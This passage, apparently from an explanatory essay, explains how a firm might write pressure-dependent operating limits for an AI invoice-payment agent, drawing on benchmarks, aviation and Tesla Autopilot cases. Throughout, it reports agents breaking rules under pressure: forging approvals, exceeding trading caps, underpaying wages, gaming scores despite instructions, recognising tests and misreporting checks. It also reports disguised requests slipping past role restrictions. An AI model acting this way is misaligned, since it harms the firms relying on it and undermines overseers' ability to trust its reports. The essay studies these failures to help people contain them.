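The firm needs to limit both total violations and the violation rate at each pressure level. If it can tolerate 15 unapproved payments a month, the agent passes only if the firm excludes high-pressure conditions. But a limit on the total alone would be too weak. Ten invoices a month at a violation rate of 50% would add only five violations, yet few firms would knowingly leave an agent in a situation where it forges half the approvals.

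The figure of 24 is also an average. If violations are independent, most months will have between 14 and 34. But if one supplier's invoice template triggers them, they may all occur in the same week.

The margin has to cover errors in the measured rates and differences between the test and real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends calling a test result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", which suggests that the result holds more widely. Levy and Perl cite work in which small changes of wording switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%. A firm can allow for sampling error by comparing the upper end of the confidence interval with its acceptable rate. It can allow for other errors and for differences from real use by setting the limit one tested level lower. In the example, that would exclude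 middle pressure and 4.5% of the work. Testing smaller steps near the limit could reduce this loss.

### Estimating exposure

Software engineers have long used the same calculation. They divide a program's inputs into groups, estimate the chance of failure in each, and weight it by the group's share of use, as *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes. They call the mix of demands on a program its operational profile, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over the inputs a system will meet in operation. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits the term to Musa in 1993.

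The weight given to each type of task can matter as much as the choice of model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its expected score is 87% if nine tasks in ten resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, but 59% if those proportions are reversed.

For the invoice agent, the expected number of violations depends most on the share of invoices handled at high pressure. If that share is 1% instead of 0.5%, the expected total rises from 24 to 34. Moving the same number of invoices from low to middle pressure adds less than half a violation.

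The firm's logs show when invoices arrived, when they were due and how long approvers took. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes estimating each group's share from such a log as an interval and carrying the interval's width into the final claim. If 5 of 1,000 logged invoices were at high pressure, the 95% interval for the true share is 0.16% to 1.16%, which means between 3 and 23 violations a month from high pressure alone. If the true share is 0.5%, a log of 200 invoices has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no high-pressure cases.

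Logs don't record a supplier's angry phone call or the pressure that builds up while the agent works. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make agents meet fewer of their constraints, and compliance fell more for the user's explicit requirements than for commonsense ones. A log of incoming invoices can't show how often that will happen. An agent that leaves awkward invoices until last will also create deadlines that the clerks never had.

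**Trial runs without live authority.** The firm can let the agent work on real invoices and propose payments without the power to make them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried something similar at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how it would behave after release. They later compared these forecasts with what the model had done in real use.

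Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. With a fivefold error in either direction, the invoice agent's 24 violations could be anything from 5 to 120. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for cases where it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate in real use was 35.2. On average, the method was no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although it usually did better where a rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Williams and colleagues trace the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and live systems, and less to changes in what users asked for.

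Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on a world that has since changed. For OpenAI's internal coding agent, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. When a third model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. An invoice agent would be easier to replay, since the firm can let it read the live records and block it from changing them.

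Trial runs also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. A detector model classed at least 98.9% of sessions from ordinary evaluations as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated sessions was much closer to the rate for real ones. But a trial measures behaviour and exposure together, so the firm has to label every run with its level of pressure to get the shares for the formula. A trial in March will also miss the year-end rush, and approvers who know that no money is moving may be slower to answer. Even OpenAI's volume is too small for the rarest cases. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

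Incident records are the best source of rare, severe cases, but they leave out the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate what share of tasks these cases make up. They also omit violations that did no visible harm. In an example from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an agent breaks a rule when dealing with a caller who really is the account holder. Nobody would report that, although an impostor could use the same shortcut. Incident records are therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating how often severe cases occur.

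Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and, separately, sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access. This is one of the few public figures on blocked tasks, but it is a share of stops, and it excludes cases where the agent found a way around the block.

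The rest of the study is even less like an accounts department. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls, and Anthropic could examine the calls only one at a time, without the session around them. It also left out groups of actions with too few calls or customers, which removes the rare cases. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In a later study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25% in seven months, so the stakes may be growing as well.

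All four sources are weakest on rare, high-pressure cases, but a firm can at least put an upper bound on how often these occur. If 10,000 logged invoices include no threat to replace the agent, the true share could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30 invoices a month. If the firm has never tested the agent under such a threat, it should assume that all 30 could end in violations, which is more than the total in the table above. It is usually easier to exclude a situation than to estimate how often it will occur. If the agent cannot accept invoices due today, the firm does not need to estimate how many will arrive. Conditions can still change during a task, though, for example if an approver goes home before it is finished.

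### When no level passes

No one will run 300 million tests of an invoice agent at each level of pressure, so the firm can't show that the agent would wipe the payment records rarely enough to meet the firm's own standard, even with no pressure. The envelope for any action that could wipe those records is therefore empty, and the firm has to withhold that action even if the agent has never wiped anything. An envelope can also be empty because the agent fails too often at the lowest level of pressure, as all four models in the PropensityBench table do when the acceptable rate is 1%.

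Aviation has the same difficulty with its limit of one failure in a billion hours, since three billion hours of failure-free testing would take one aircraft more than 300,000 years. Its software standard, DO-178, instead requires makers to document and trace the program's whole development. Nobody can yet inspect a language model in that way. According to Levy and Perl, mathematical proofs about neural networks become unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons. They propose statistical tests instead, and demonstrate them on an automatic braking system. The tests estimate how often small random changes to an input cause an error, which is a much narrower question than what an agent will do when it cannot get an approval.

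Withholding an action means taking away every tool that can perform it. Removing a "delete records" command achieves little if the agent can still run any database command. Once the agent has no way to perform the action, the firm no longer needs a violation rate for it.

The firm may also be able to make the harm less severe. A daily backup that the agent can't reach would limit the loss from wiped records to a day's work, and the acceptable rate might then rise from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. Alternatively, the agent could prepare the action and a person could confirm it. If each independently makes the mistake once in 10,000 cases, both will make it in the same case once in 100 million. But a deadline that pushes the agent towards a shortcut will probably push the person towards it too, so the real rate would be higher.

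Most agents might lose little usefulness if they couldn't take irreversible actions. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its study as irreversible. An agent whose whole job is to send money would have a much higher share of irreversible calls, and the firm may find that the work left inside the envelope isn't worth automating.

### When violations jump at the first step

The invoice agent's violation rate is ten times higher at middle pressure than at low pressure, but it is still only 0.1%. If the firm counts 1% of its invoices as low pressure when they are actually at middle pressure, the error adds about one violation a month. If the rate at middle pressure were 30%, close to Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate at PropensityBench's first level, the same error would add about 300 violations a month.

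Ling and colleagues found jumps of this size in financial agents. In their 30-period portfolio task, the target return rose every ten periods. All eight models kept to the cap on position size for the first ten periods. The target then rose above what any permitted trade could earn, and seven of the eight models broke the cap in 90–100% of their actions over the next ten periods. The seven included GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had the lowest violation rates in the single-decision tests.

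The jump came when the agent could no longer meet its target within the rules. In a second task, the agents set wages, and the final cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. All eight models obeyed the minimum until that target, when five began paying less than the minimum in 47–100% of their actions. The other three never did. Because the targets got harder in large steps, the experiment can't show how the models would behave just past the point where the rules and the target conflict.

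With an agent like this, a firm does better to work out in advance which tasks the agent can finish within the rules. It can't start with a loose limit and tighten it when violations begin to rise because, as Ling and colleagues point out, a monitor that looks for a gradual rise would detect the change only after it had happened. If approvals take up to four days, an invoice due in three may leave the agent no permitted way to pay on time. The limit should then require more than four days before the due date, with extra time for a slow approver, even if the tests at three days happened to go well.

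## Writing the limits down

A firm writes an envelope by copying the settings of its tests. If the agent passed with payment due in five days and one approval request unanswered, those two conditions become the limit. Any clerk who looks up the due date will get the same answer, whereas a rule that allows the agent to work "under moderate pressure" leaves each clerk to decide what is moderate.

### Signs an operator can check

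The document has to name visible things that tend to come with pressure. For the invoice agent, the firm could use five.

| Source of pressure | What the firm checks | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Days left in the payment ledger | An email that falsely calls an invoice urgent |
| Blocked route | Approval requests that failed or got no answer | A tool that returns wrong data without an error |
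| Contradictory instructions | Two current instructions that differ on the same invoice | A clash between a rule and a vague target, such as keeping suppliers happy |
| News of the agent's replacement | Mentions of replacement in any text the agent reads | A hint, such as an invoice from a rival AI company |
| Money at stake | The size of the invoice and of any late fee | A supplier that will go bankrupt if payment is late |

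All these checks rely on records, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong, as Buchanan found at home. The agent must not be able to edit those records, because an agent that can change a due date can also change which limits apply to it.

Each sign also has to match something the testers varied. In PropensityBench's messages about time, the sender's rank rises as the deadline shortens. A firm that took its rated level from those runs but checked only the deadline would have no evidence about how the model behaves when the chief executive sets a relaxed deadline.

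Even a small share of missed cases can matter. Suppose an email has put the agent under high pressure in 2% of the invoices that the ledger marks as low pressure. With the violation rates assumed earlier, 0.01% at low pressure and 2% at high, the true rate among all the invoices marked low pressure would be 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 2%, or about 0.05%, which is five times what the firm expects. Reviewers can look for such cases by reading a sample of whole sessions, including the emails.

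### Design domains in driving and beyond

Carmakers have had to describe similar limits. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) quote the engineering body SAE's definition of a design domain, which covers limits of place, weather and time of day, as well as things that must be present or absent, such as certain kinds of traffic. An AI's operating envelope could likewise require an approver to be on duty.

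The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sort operating conditions under the same three headings: scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Both divide each heading into narrower ones until the conditions can be measured, so "weather" becomes rainfall, snowfall and wind. Neither has a heading for pressure, meaning conditions that give the software a reason to break a rule rather than just making driving harder, as rain does.

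The layered structure would suit other kinds of AI, as Khlaaf proposed in work for Trail of Bits. Many firms that use a model had no part in building it, but they can write a design domain themselves. Without one, Khlaaf argues, they can't tell when the system stops behaving as intended. She wants assessors to consider every category in her scheme, even those where they see no risk, and then rate each hazard by its probability and severity within the stated conditions.

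Her scheme also lists nine roles for a person who works alongside the system, from correcting its output to being accountable for it, because a vaguely described role hides the risks of relying on that person. "An approver is on duty" is too vague. The invoice firm should say whether the approver checks the goods against the order, checks only the amount, or just clicks a button.

Pressure could be a new category in such a scheme, with the five signs as subheadings. The firm would still describe the agent's situation in terms people understand.

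### Whether the model's limits match the written ones

Ryan and McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, think this is where the approach goes wrong for machine learning. When a physical part has a permitted temperature range, a simple sensor shows when the part leaves it, and the human operator understands the range much as the designers did. A neural network works on arrays of numbers and can make errors that a person would not expect. In their example, an image-recognition program labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and gave the distracted safety driver no warning.

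Conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as fog, may not be the ones that cause the network to fail. Ryan and McDermid expect that a tighter written domain and more tests of unusual cases would close a few gaps at most, and might give engineers false confidence.

PropensityBench found that agents' violation rates rose when the forbidden tools had harmless-sounding names. An operating envelope defined only in days and failed requests would not have distinguished the two versions of the test.

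Ryan and McDermid would start from the human description, train the system, and then probe it to find the domain in which it actually works. Engineers would design protections for the gaps and retrain the system only when a gap posed a severe risk that nothing else could reduce, because retraining may open gaps elsewhere. Ryan and McDermid's paper is a short position statement without a worked-out method, and they are unsure how feasible the idea is.

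Pressure testing is a crude form of that probing, since testers learn by experiment which conditions change the agent's behaviour. But they can only vary the conditions they think of, so they should include some changes that look irrelevant, such as new tool names, a different invoice layout or the same request in another language. If one of them affects the violation rate, the firm can restrict that feature in the envelope, for example by allowing only the tool names used in the tests. A written domain can then exclude the conditions in which testers found failures, though being inside it is weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for a motor.

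### Less autonomy in worse conditions

A design domain either permits a car to drive in given conditions or forbids it. A firm may want to take away some of an agent's freedom before taking away all of it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure that allows this. It is a position paper and does not report tests of the design.

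In this design, an agent's plan goes through three checks. The first compares the plan with the user's instructions and the organisation's policies before the agent has observed anything. The second determines whether current conditions allow the plan, and the third monitors the action while it happens.

The envelope belongs to the second check. Let W be the set of all situations the agent could meet in use. The design domain is a certified subset of W, meaning the situations in which someone has established that the agent may act. It covers five kinds of condition:

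- physical layout, including obstacles
- what the sensors can detect
- context, such as the time of day and how many people are present
- governance, meaning who may authorise what
- social rules, such as privacy

The first three come from automated driving. Bensalem and colleagues add the other two because agents work inside institutions. For example, a robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it.

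Within the domain, the agent has an autonomy envelope:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the system's estimate of the current situation. L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, the system must reduce autonomy, restrict actions or bring the agent to a safe state.

The paper's example is a care robot with a language model as its planner. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if anyone needs it, and not disturb people who are resting. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the second check blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. Someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, and the robot reports back with a new map of the obstacles.

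The second check always gives the same result for the same estimate, so an auditor can reproduce it. The system accounts for uncertainty earlier, when it estimates the probability that it is outside the domain and sets its safety margin accordingly. For example, if the invoice firm's calendar is often wrong about who is at work, the firm could treat an approver as absent until that person has answered a message.

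None of the five kinds of condition covers pressure. The robot has a deadline, but the paper treats it as part of the task, not as something that might change the model's behavior. If the resident of Room 12 rests until 15:00, the robot can't both meet the deadline and obey the rest rule, which is a goal conflict. The first check would reject a plan to enter anyway, and the model would have to write another. Each rejection is another failed attempt at the task, much like a tool failure in PropensityBench, so an envelope that covers pressure should also count rejected plans.

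### What the proposal leaves unproved

Bensalem and colleagues derive a bound on the safety of the whole system. If the guarantees of the three checks hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This is true even if the failures are related. If each of the three guarantees holds in 99% of tasks, the system is safe in at least 97% of them, so the invoice agent could still have up to 3,000 unsafe tasks a month. Promising an average of no more than 15 in 100,000 would require the three failure rates to add up to at most 0.015%, or 0.005% each. By the 3/p rule, showing a rate that low takes about 60,000 runs without a failure for each check.

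The paper gives only illustrative values for these probabilities, not measured ones. Its authors argue that standard statistical methods don't apply, partly because identical instructions can lead to different plans. That reason is weak, since separate runs can differ and still be independent, as coin tosses are. Their other, stronger reason is that each step within a run depends on the earlier ones, and a single misleading prompt may defeat several checks if they use the same language model. They know of no method that handles all of this together, and they describe their bounds as "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

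The paper also argues that an adequate design needs at least three stages. The proof assumes that some failures become visible only while the agent is moving through the world. That assumption is natural for a robot, but an invoice agent doesn't physically move, and its third check might be little more than a review of each payment as it goes out.

Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions drift away from the certified ones. That requires a measure of distance between situations, which nobody has for the meanings a language model handles. Without such a measure, there is also no common unit of pressure. Bensalem and colleagues also leave open how to balance safety against usefulness, since a system that blocked every action would pass all three checks. If the model changes, someone has to estimate all the probabilities again.

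A firm can't learn from the paper how safe its agent is. The paper's three-part envelope is still a good format for a specification, because the firm has to state what the agent loses as conditions get worse.

### A specimen for the invoice agent

The sample below uses that format and adds pressure. The numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example. "Days left" means days until payment is due on an invoice that still lacks a valid approval. If more than one row applies, the agent follows the lowest of those rows.

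| Condition | How the firm recognises it | Autonomy level | Permitted tools | Longest run before a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | At least 7 days left, approver on duty, no unanswered request | Pays any listed supplier once the approval arrives | Read records, message approver, pay | 100 invoices |
| Middle pressure (the rated level) | At least 5 days left, approver on duty, one unanswered request at most | Pays only suppliers it has paid before, once the approval arrives | Read records, message approver, pay | 10 invoices |
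| Above the rated level | A second unanswered request, no approver on duty, a supplier's threat, or a large late fee | Prepares the payment for a clerk to make | Read records, message approver | 1 invoice |
| Goal conflict | Fewer than 5 days left, or instructions that the agent can't all obey | Hands the case to a clerk | Message the duty clerk | Stops at once |
| News of replacement | Any text about replacing the agent | Does not run | None | None |

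In every row, separate software refuses payments above $5,000, and the agent has no write access to approvals, due dates or the table itself.

The row for goal conflict differs from the row above it in more than degree. An invoice due in a month belongs in this row if one manager has told the agent to wait for approval and another has told it to pay at once. The five-day limit comes from the firm's own approval times, which run up to four days, and it marks the kind of point at which Ling and colleagues' agents abruptly began to break their rules. The row therefore removes the payment tool instead of only requiring more care. Some invoices that the firm earlier counted as middle pressure now go to clerks.

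Contradictory instructions are the hardest sign to check, because software can't reliably compare instructions written as free text. It can compare them if managers enter them in a form with fields for the supplier, the date and the approval needed. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal instructions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem.

The checkpoint length H, the number of invoices between a clerk's reviews, depends on the violation rate p. The chance of at least one violation between reviews is 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ, which is close to pH when pH is small. A firm that wants to keep this chance at 1% therefore sets H = 0.01/p. That gives 100 invoices at low pressure (p = 0.01%) and 10 at middle pressure (p = 0.1%). At the 2% measured for high pressure, it gives half an invoice, so the agent may not make any payment without review.

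At 100,000 invoices a month, the firm would need about 950 reviews at low pressure and up to 450 at middle pressure. The formula assumes that violations are independent. If the agent gets worse as a run goes on, the checkpoint should also come no later than the end of the longest tested run.

The middle row allows a short deadline together with one unanswered request because testers ran those two together. They could not have tested every combination, since five signs at three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and at 1,500 clean runs per combination the firm would need 364,500 runs. The specimen lets the agent pay in only two rows. If testers run the most severe case in each, and the agent does no worse in milder ones, 3,000 clean runs are enough. The work the agent still does in the third row needs separate tests, because an agent that can't pay can still put false information into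 the payment it prepares.

Above the table, the firm should record the exact model version, the agent's instructions, the names of its tools and the dates of the tests. The table is of little use without the version number, because open interference varied widely between versions of one model in Lynch and colleagues' trials.

### How flight 587 broke up inside its speed limit

Most limits in the specimen apply to one invoice at one moment, so an agent can stay within all of them while problems accumulate. Something similar happened to American Airlines flight 587 on 12 November 2001. The Airbus A300-600 took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew into the 747's wake. The first officer pushed the rudder fully right, left, right, left and right again within about seven seconds. The fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

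*In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the aircraft was flying at about 251 knots when the fin failed, below its manoeuvring speed of 270 knots. The fin was as strong as its certification required, but the load on it was about twice the limit load and well above the ultimate load. A mechanical limiter restricted how far the rudder could move at that speed, but not how often it could reverse.

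The first officer made each new pedal movement while the aircraft was still swinging from the last, and its sideways angle to the airflow grew until the load broke the fin. The first push alone was not enough to break it. If the first officer had stopped at any point before the break, the aircraft would have straightened itself. The manoeuvring speed covers only a single full movement, because engineers assume that the pilot then lets the aircraft settle.

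Many pilots didn't know about this assumption. A manager at American Airlines told the NTSB that most of the company's pilots thought the aircraft could withstand right, left and right rudder movements below manoeuvring speed. The FAA's handbook at the time encouraged the mistake by stating that any combination of control movements below that speed should not overload the aircraft. The engineers had calculated the speed correctly, but the handbook left out the assumption it depended on. A firm that writes an envelope should therefore list the conditions that each limit does not cover next to that limit.

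Regulators added this pattern to the design rules 21 years after the crash. The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) requires new designs of large aircraft to withstand rapid reversals of the rudder pedals. For aircraft with powered rudders, *Rudder Control Reversal Conditions* (2022) specifies three or more full reversals.

The invoice agent could meet a comparable pattern if managers told it to pay an invoice, then to hold it, and then repeated both instructions. Only one instruction is in force at any moment and payment isn't due for a month, so the pressure would count as low under the specimen throughout. The agent could also handle twenty invoices that each have one unanswered request. Each invoice would count as middle pressure, but the agent's context would contain twenty failures.

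The fact that such patterns broke a fin doesn't mean they also harm an agent. PropensityBench can't show whether they do, because its messages always escalate in the same order. Testers could run the same messages in different orders and compare the violation rates. Until then, the firm can add limits that cover the whole run, ending it after the third unanswered request on any invoices or the second reversal of an instruction. Each count needs a stated period, as a motor's duty cycle does, and here the period is one run from a fresh start.

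### Limiting access and consequences instead

A firm could avoid most of this work by giving the agent few tools, capping the loss any action can cause, and leaving pressure out of the document. A payment cap works the same whether a deadline is an hour or a month away, and the firm can check it by trying to exceed it. The cap still holds after a model update, and it holds even if the model recognised its tests and behaved better in them than it does in use.

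Limiting consequences is also an ordinary part of safety engineering. Khlaaf describes safety functions as measures that reduce the frequency of a harmful event, its consequences, or both. A pressure limit reduces the frequency of violations and a payment cap reduces their consequences, so a firm can compare the two by the loss each prevents. The table uses the monthly violations from the earlier example, 24 in total and 14 without high pressure, and assumes that each violation costs the firm the full amount of the cap.

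| | Cap of $5,000 | Cap of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure limit | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| High pressure excluded | $70,000 | $14,000 |

On these numbers, lowering the cap saves much more than excluding high pressure. But it sends every invoice between $1,000 and $5,000 back to the clerks, while excluding high pressure gives up only 0.5% of the work. A firm whose invoices are nearly all small should probably lower the cap first.

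Leaving pressure out makes the most sense when software can enforce the rule directly. In Ling and colleagues' portfolio task, a trading system that rejected oversized orders would have prevented every breach of the position cap, whatever the target. A similar check would have enforced the minimum wage in their second task.

Enforcing limits in software works less well when an agent can do harm with access that its job requires, for example by trading on private information. Software can reject an order that is too large, but it can't easily tell which information led the agent to place it. Similarly, the invoice agent could tell an approver that it had checked a supplier's bank details when it had not. The approver would then give a genuine approval, and the payment software would find nothing wrong. The firm could stop the agent from messaging approvers, but then the agent couldn't do its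 job.

For harms like these, the firm has to reduce how often the agent misbehaves, and a pressure limit is one way to do that. It is less certain than limiting access, because it depends on test results and on signs of pressure that can miss cases. The specimen combines the two measures by removing the agent's payment tool above the rated pressure, so the firm doesn't have to predict what the agent would do with it. If the signs miss a case and the agent keeps the tool, the $5,000 cap still limits the loss on each payment.

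A sensible order is to set access limits first, since they hold in all conditions, and then spend the testing budget on the harms that remain. Some agents can do very little harm once their access is limited. An agent that only sorts incoming invoices into folders hardly needs a pressure limit, because a clerk can undo its worst mistake in a minute.

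## Enforcing the limits in use

A written envelope cannot keep an agent within its limits on its own. The invoice firm can warn its staff, instruct the model, or rely on the model to refuse work outside its job. It can also watch for signs of pressure, or build the limits into the software that gives the agent its tools. Warnings, instructions and refusals depend on a person or a model choosing to comply, often when complying means missing a deadline.

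### Autopilot and warnings without a lockout

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report on a fatal crash in California, the owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the system's limitations. Drivers also had to accept a notice saying the steering function was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. But they could switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings.

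The software did limit the car's speed on roads without a centre divider, to at most 5 mph above the posted limit. Tesla had therefore programmed the car to drive more slowly on a kind of road that the notice excluded, but not to refuse to drive there.

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a truck that was crossing the highway. Tesla's manual recommended Autopilot only for highways and limited-access roads, which have no side turnings, but the car did not enforce this. Reuters' *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) quotes Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as saying that Tesla let the driver use the system outside the environment it was designed for. Brown was also not watching the road. The NTSB found that he and the truck driver had at least ten seconds to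 see each other.

In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers add safeguards to restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five carmakers replied with the steps they were taking, but Tesla did not. During the California investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to Autopilot because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck at Delray Beach, Florida, and the crash was again fatal. More than 34 side roads and driveways joined that highway within about five miles.

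The NTSB cannot force a carmaker to act. Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, reports that the NTSB's chair was still asking Tesla for an answer four years later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had told the NTSB that it had no plans to check whether carmakers were building in such safeguards. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles.

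NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them the front of the car hit something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. In 109 cases investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of these it was at least five seconds. The drivers had passed Tesla's checks for attention, but these measured force on the steering wheel, which is little evidence of where a driver is looking.

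In 2017, Tesla defended Autopilot by saying it "significantly increases safety", citing an earlier government study. If that were true on every kind of road, a lockout could lead to more deaths. Crash counts aren't enough to test the claim because they don't include the miles drivers covered safely on unsuitable roads. Tesla's figures aren't enough either, because NHTSA found that the company largely received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The case for a lockout rests more on the pattern of the crashes. An attentive driver could often have avoided them, and Tesla could foresee them after 2016.

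In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. The trade site Teslarati quotes the full remedy, which also included extra checks on drivers who used Autopilot's steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Suspension is a lockout, but it depends on the driver's inattention rather than the type of road, so an attentive driver could still use the system on a road with cross-traffic.

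Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) adds that NHTSA tested cars with the camera covered, before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

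By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That month it stopped including the steering function in new Model 3 and Model Y cars, as Dagens' *Tesla drops Autopilot branding after public pressure pushes it back* reports. It then dropped the name "Autopilot" in the US and Canada to avoid a 30-day suspension of its California licences, according to Tech Times' *Tesla Escapes California Sales Suspension After Dropping 'Autopilot' from Marketing* (2026). NHTSA has since stepped up an investigation of Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system that drivers must also supervise.

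If the invoice firm only tells its staff not to give the agent invoices due within five days, it is relying on the same kind of safeguard as Tesla's manual. A clerk with an invoice due today will be the most tempted to ignore the instruction, so it is most likely to fail in the cases it was written for.

### Instructions and the model's own refusals

The firm can instead tell the model not to pay any invoice with fewer than five days left. The model will read this instruction every time, but explicit instructions often failed to stop PropensityBench's agents from using the dangerous tool. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in all 21 runs of one task, despite clear instructions not to.

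A more modest hope is that a model will recognise work that isn't part of its job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It turned each model into 21 agents with specific purposes, such as scheduling medical appointments. Each agent's instructions described its role, what it should and should not answer, and how to decline, with examples.

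The researchers then asked each model about 224,000 questions in English, Chinese and Hindi. Some were within the agent's job. Others were factual exam questions on unrelated subjects, which the agent should have declined. In a third set, a language model had rewritten the exam questions to look like the agent's usual work but still ask for the same answer. The table shows how often five of the models accepted each kind of question in English.

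| Model | Within the job | Off-topic, asked directly | Off-topic, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 19.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 5.8% | 81.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 0.1% | 23.6% |

On average, Qwen-3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 accepted 12% of off-topic questions when they were undisguised and 83% when they were disguised. (The 70.72% in the paper's text is the rise in percentage points.) Mistral accepted far fewer of the disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the requests it was supposed to handle.

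Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal into one score, the harmonic mean of the two rates. Mistral and Qwen-3 get similar scores, 80.0 and 77.8, but would behave very differently at an invoice firm. Mistral would send thousands of ordinary invoices back to the clerks, while Qwen-3 would accept most of the disguised ones.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 accepted 54% of the disguised questions in English, fewer than the 235-billion-parameter version, so a larger model is not always safer. The larger version accepted only 38% of them in Hindi, so results in one language are a poor guide to another. Adding a few lines that pointed the model back to its instructions improved refusals by up to 41% but still left many failures.

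These questions were harmless, and nothing in the test gave the model a reason to break the rule, so it measures whether a model can tell what its job is without pressure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though Lei and colleagues show ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 making the same mistake. A disguised request could also be innocent. In an accounts department, a manager who asks the agent to "correct the payment record" for an overdue invoice may really be asking for a payment without approval, and probably won't think of it as an attack.

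### Reducing the pressure that reaches the model

A firm could also try to shield the model from some of the pressure. Jiang and Tang tested this in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They took existing tests of agents on tasks such as planning trips and using websites, added a medical scenario, and imposed strict rules that conflicted with the user's goal. In one task, the user had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, the rules forbade flying, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. Where no permitted plan existed, the correct response was to refuse and explain why.

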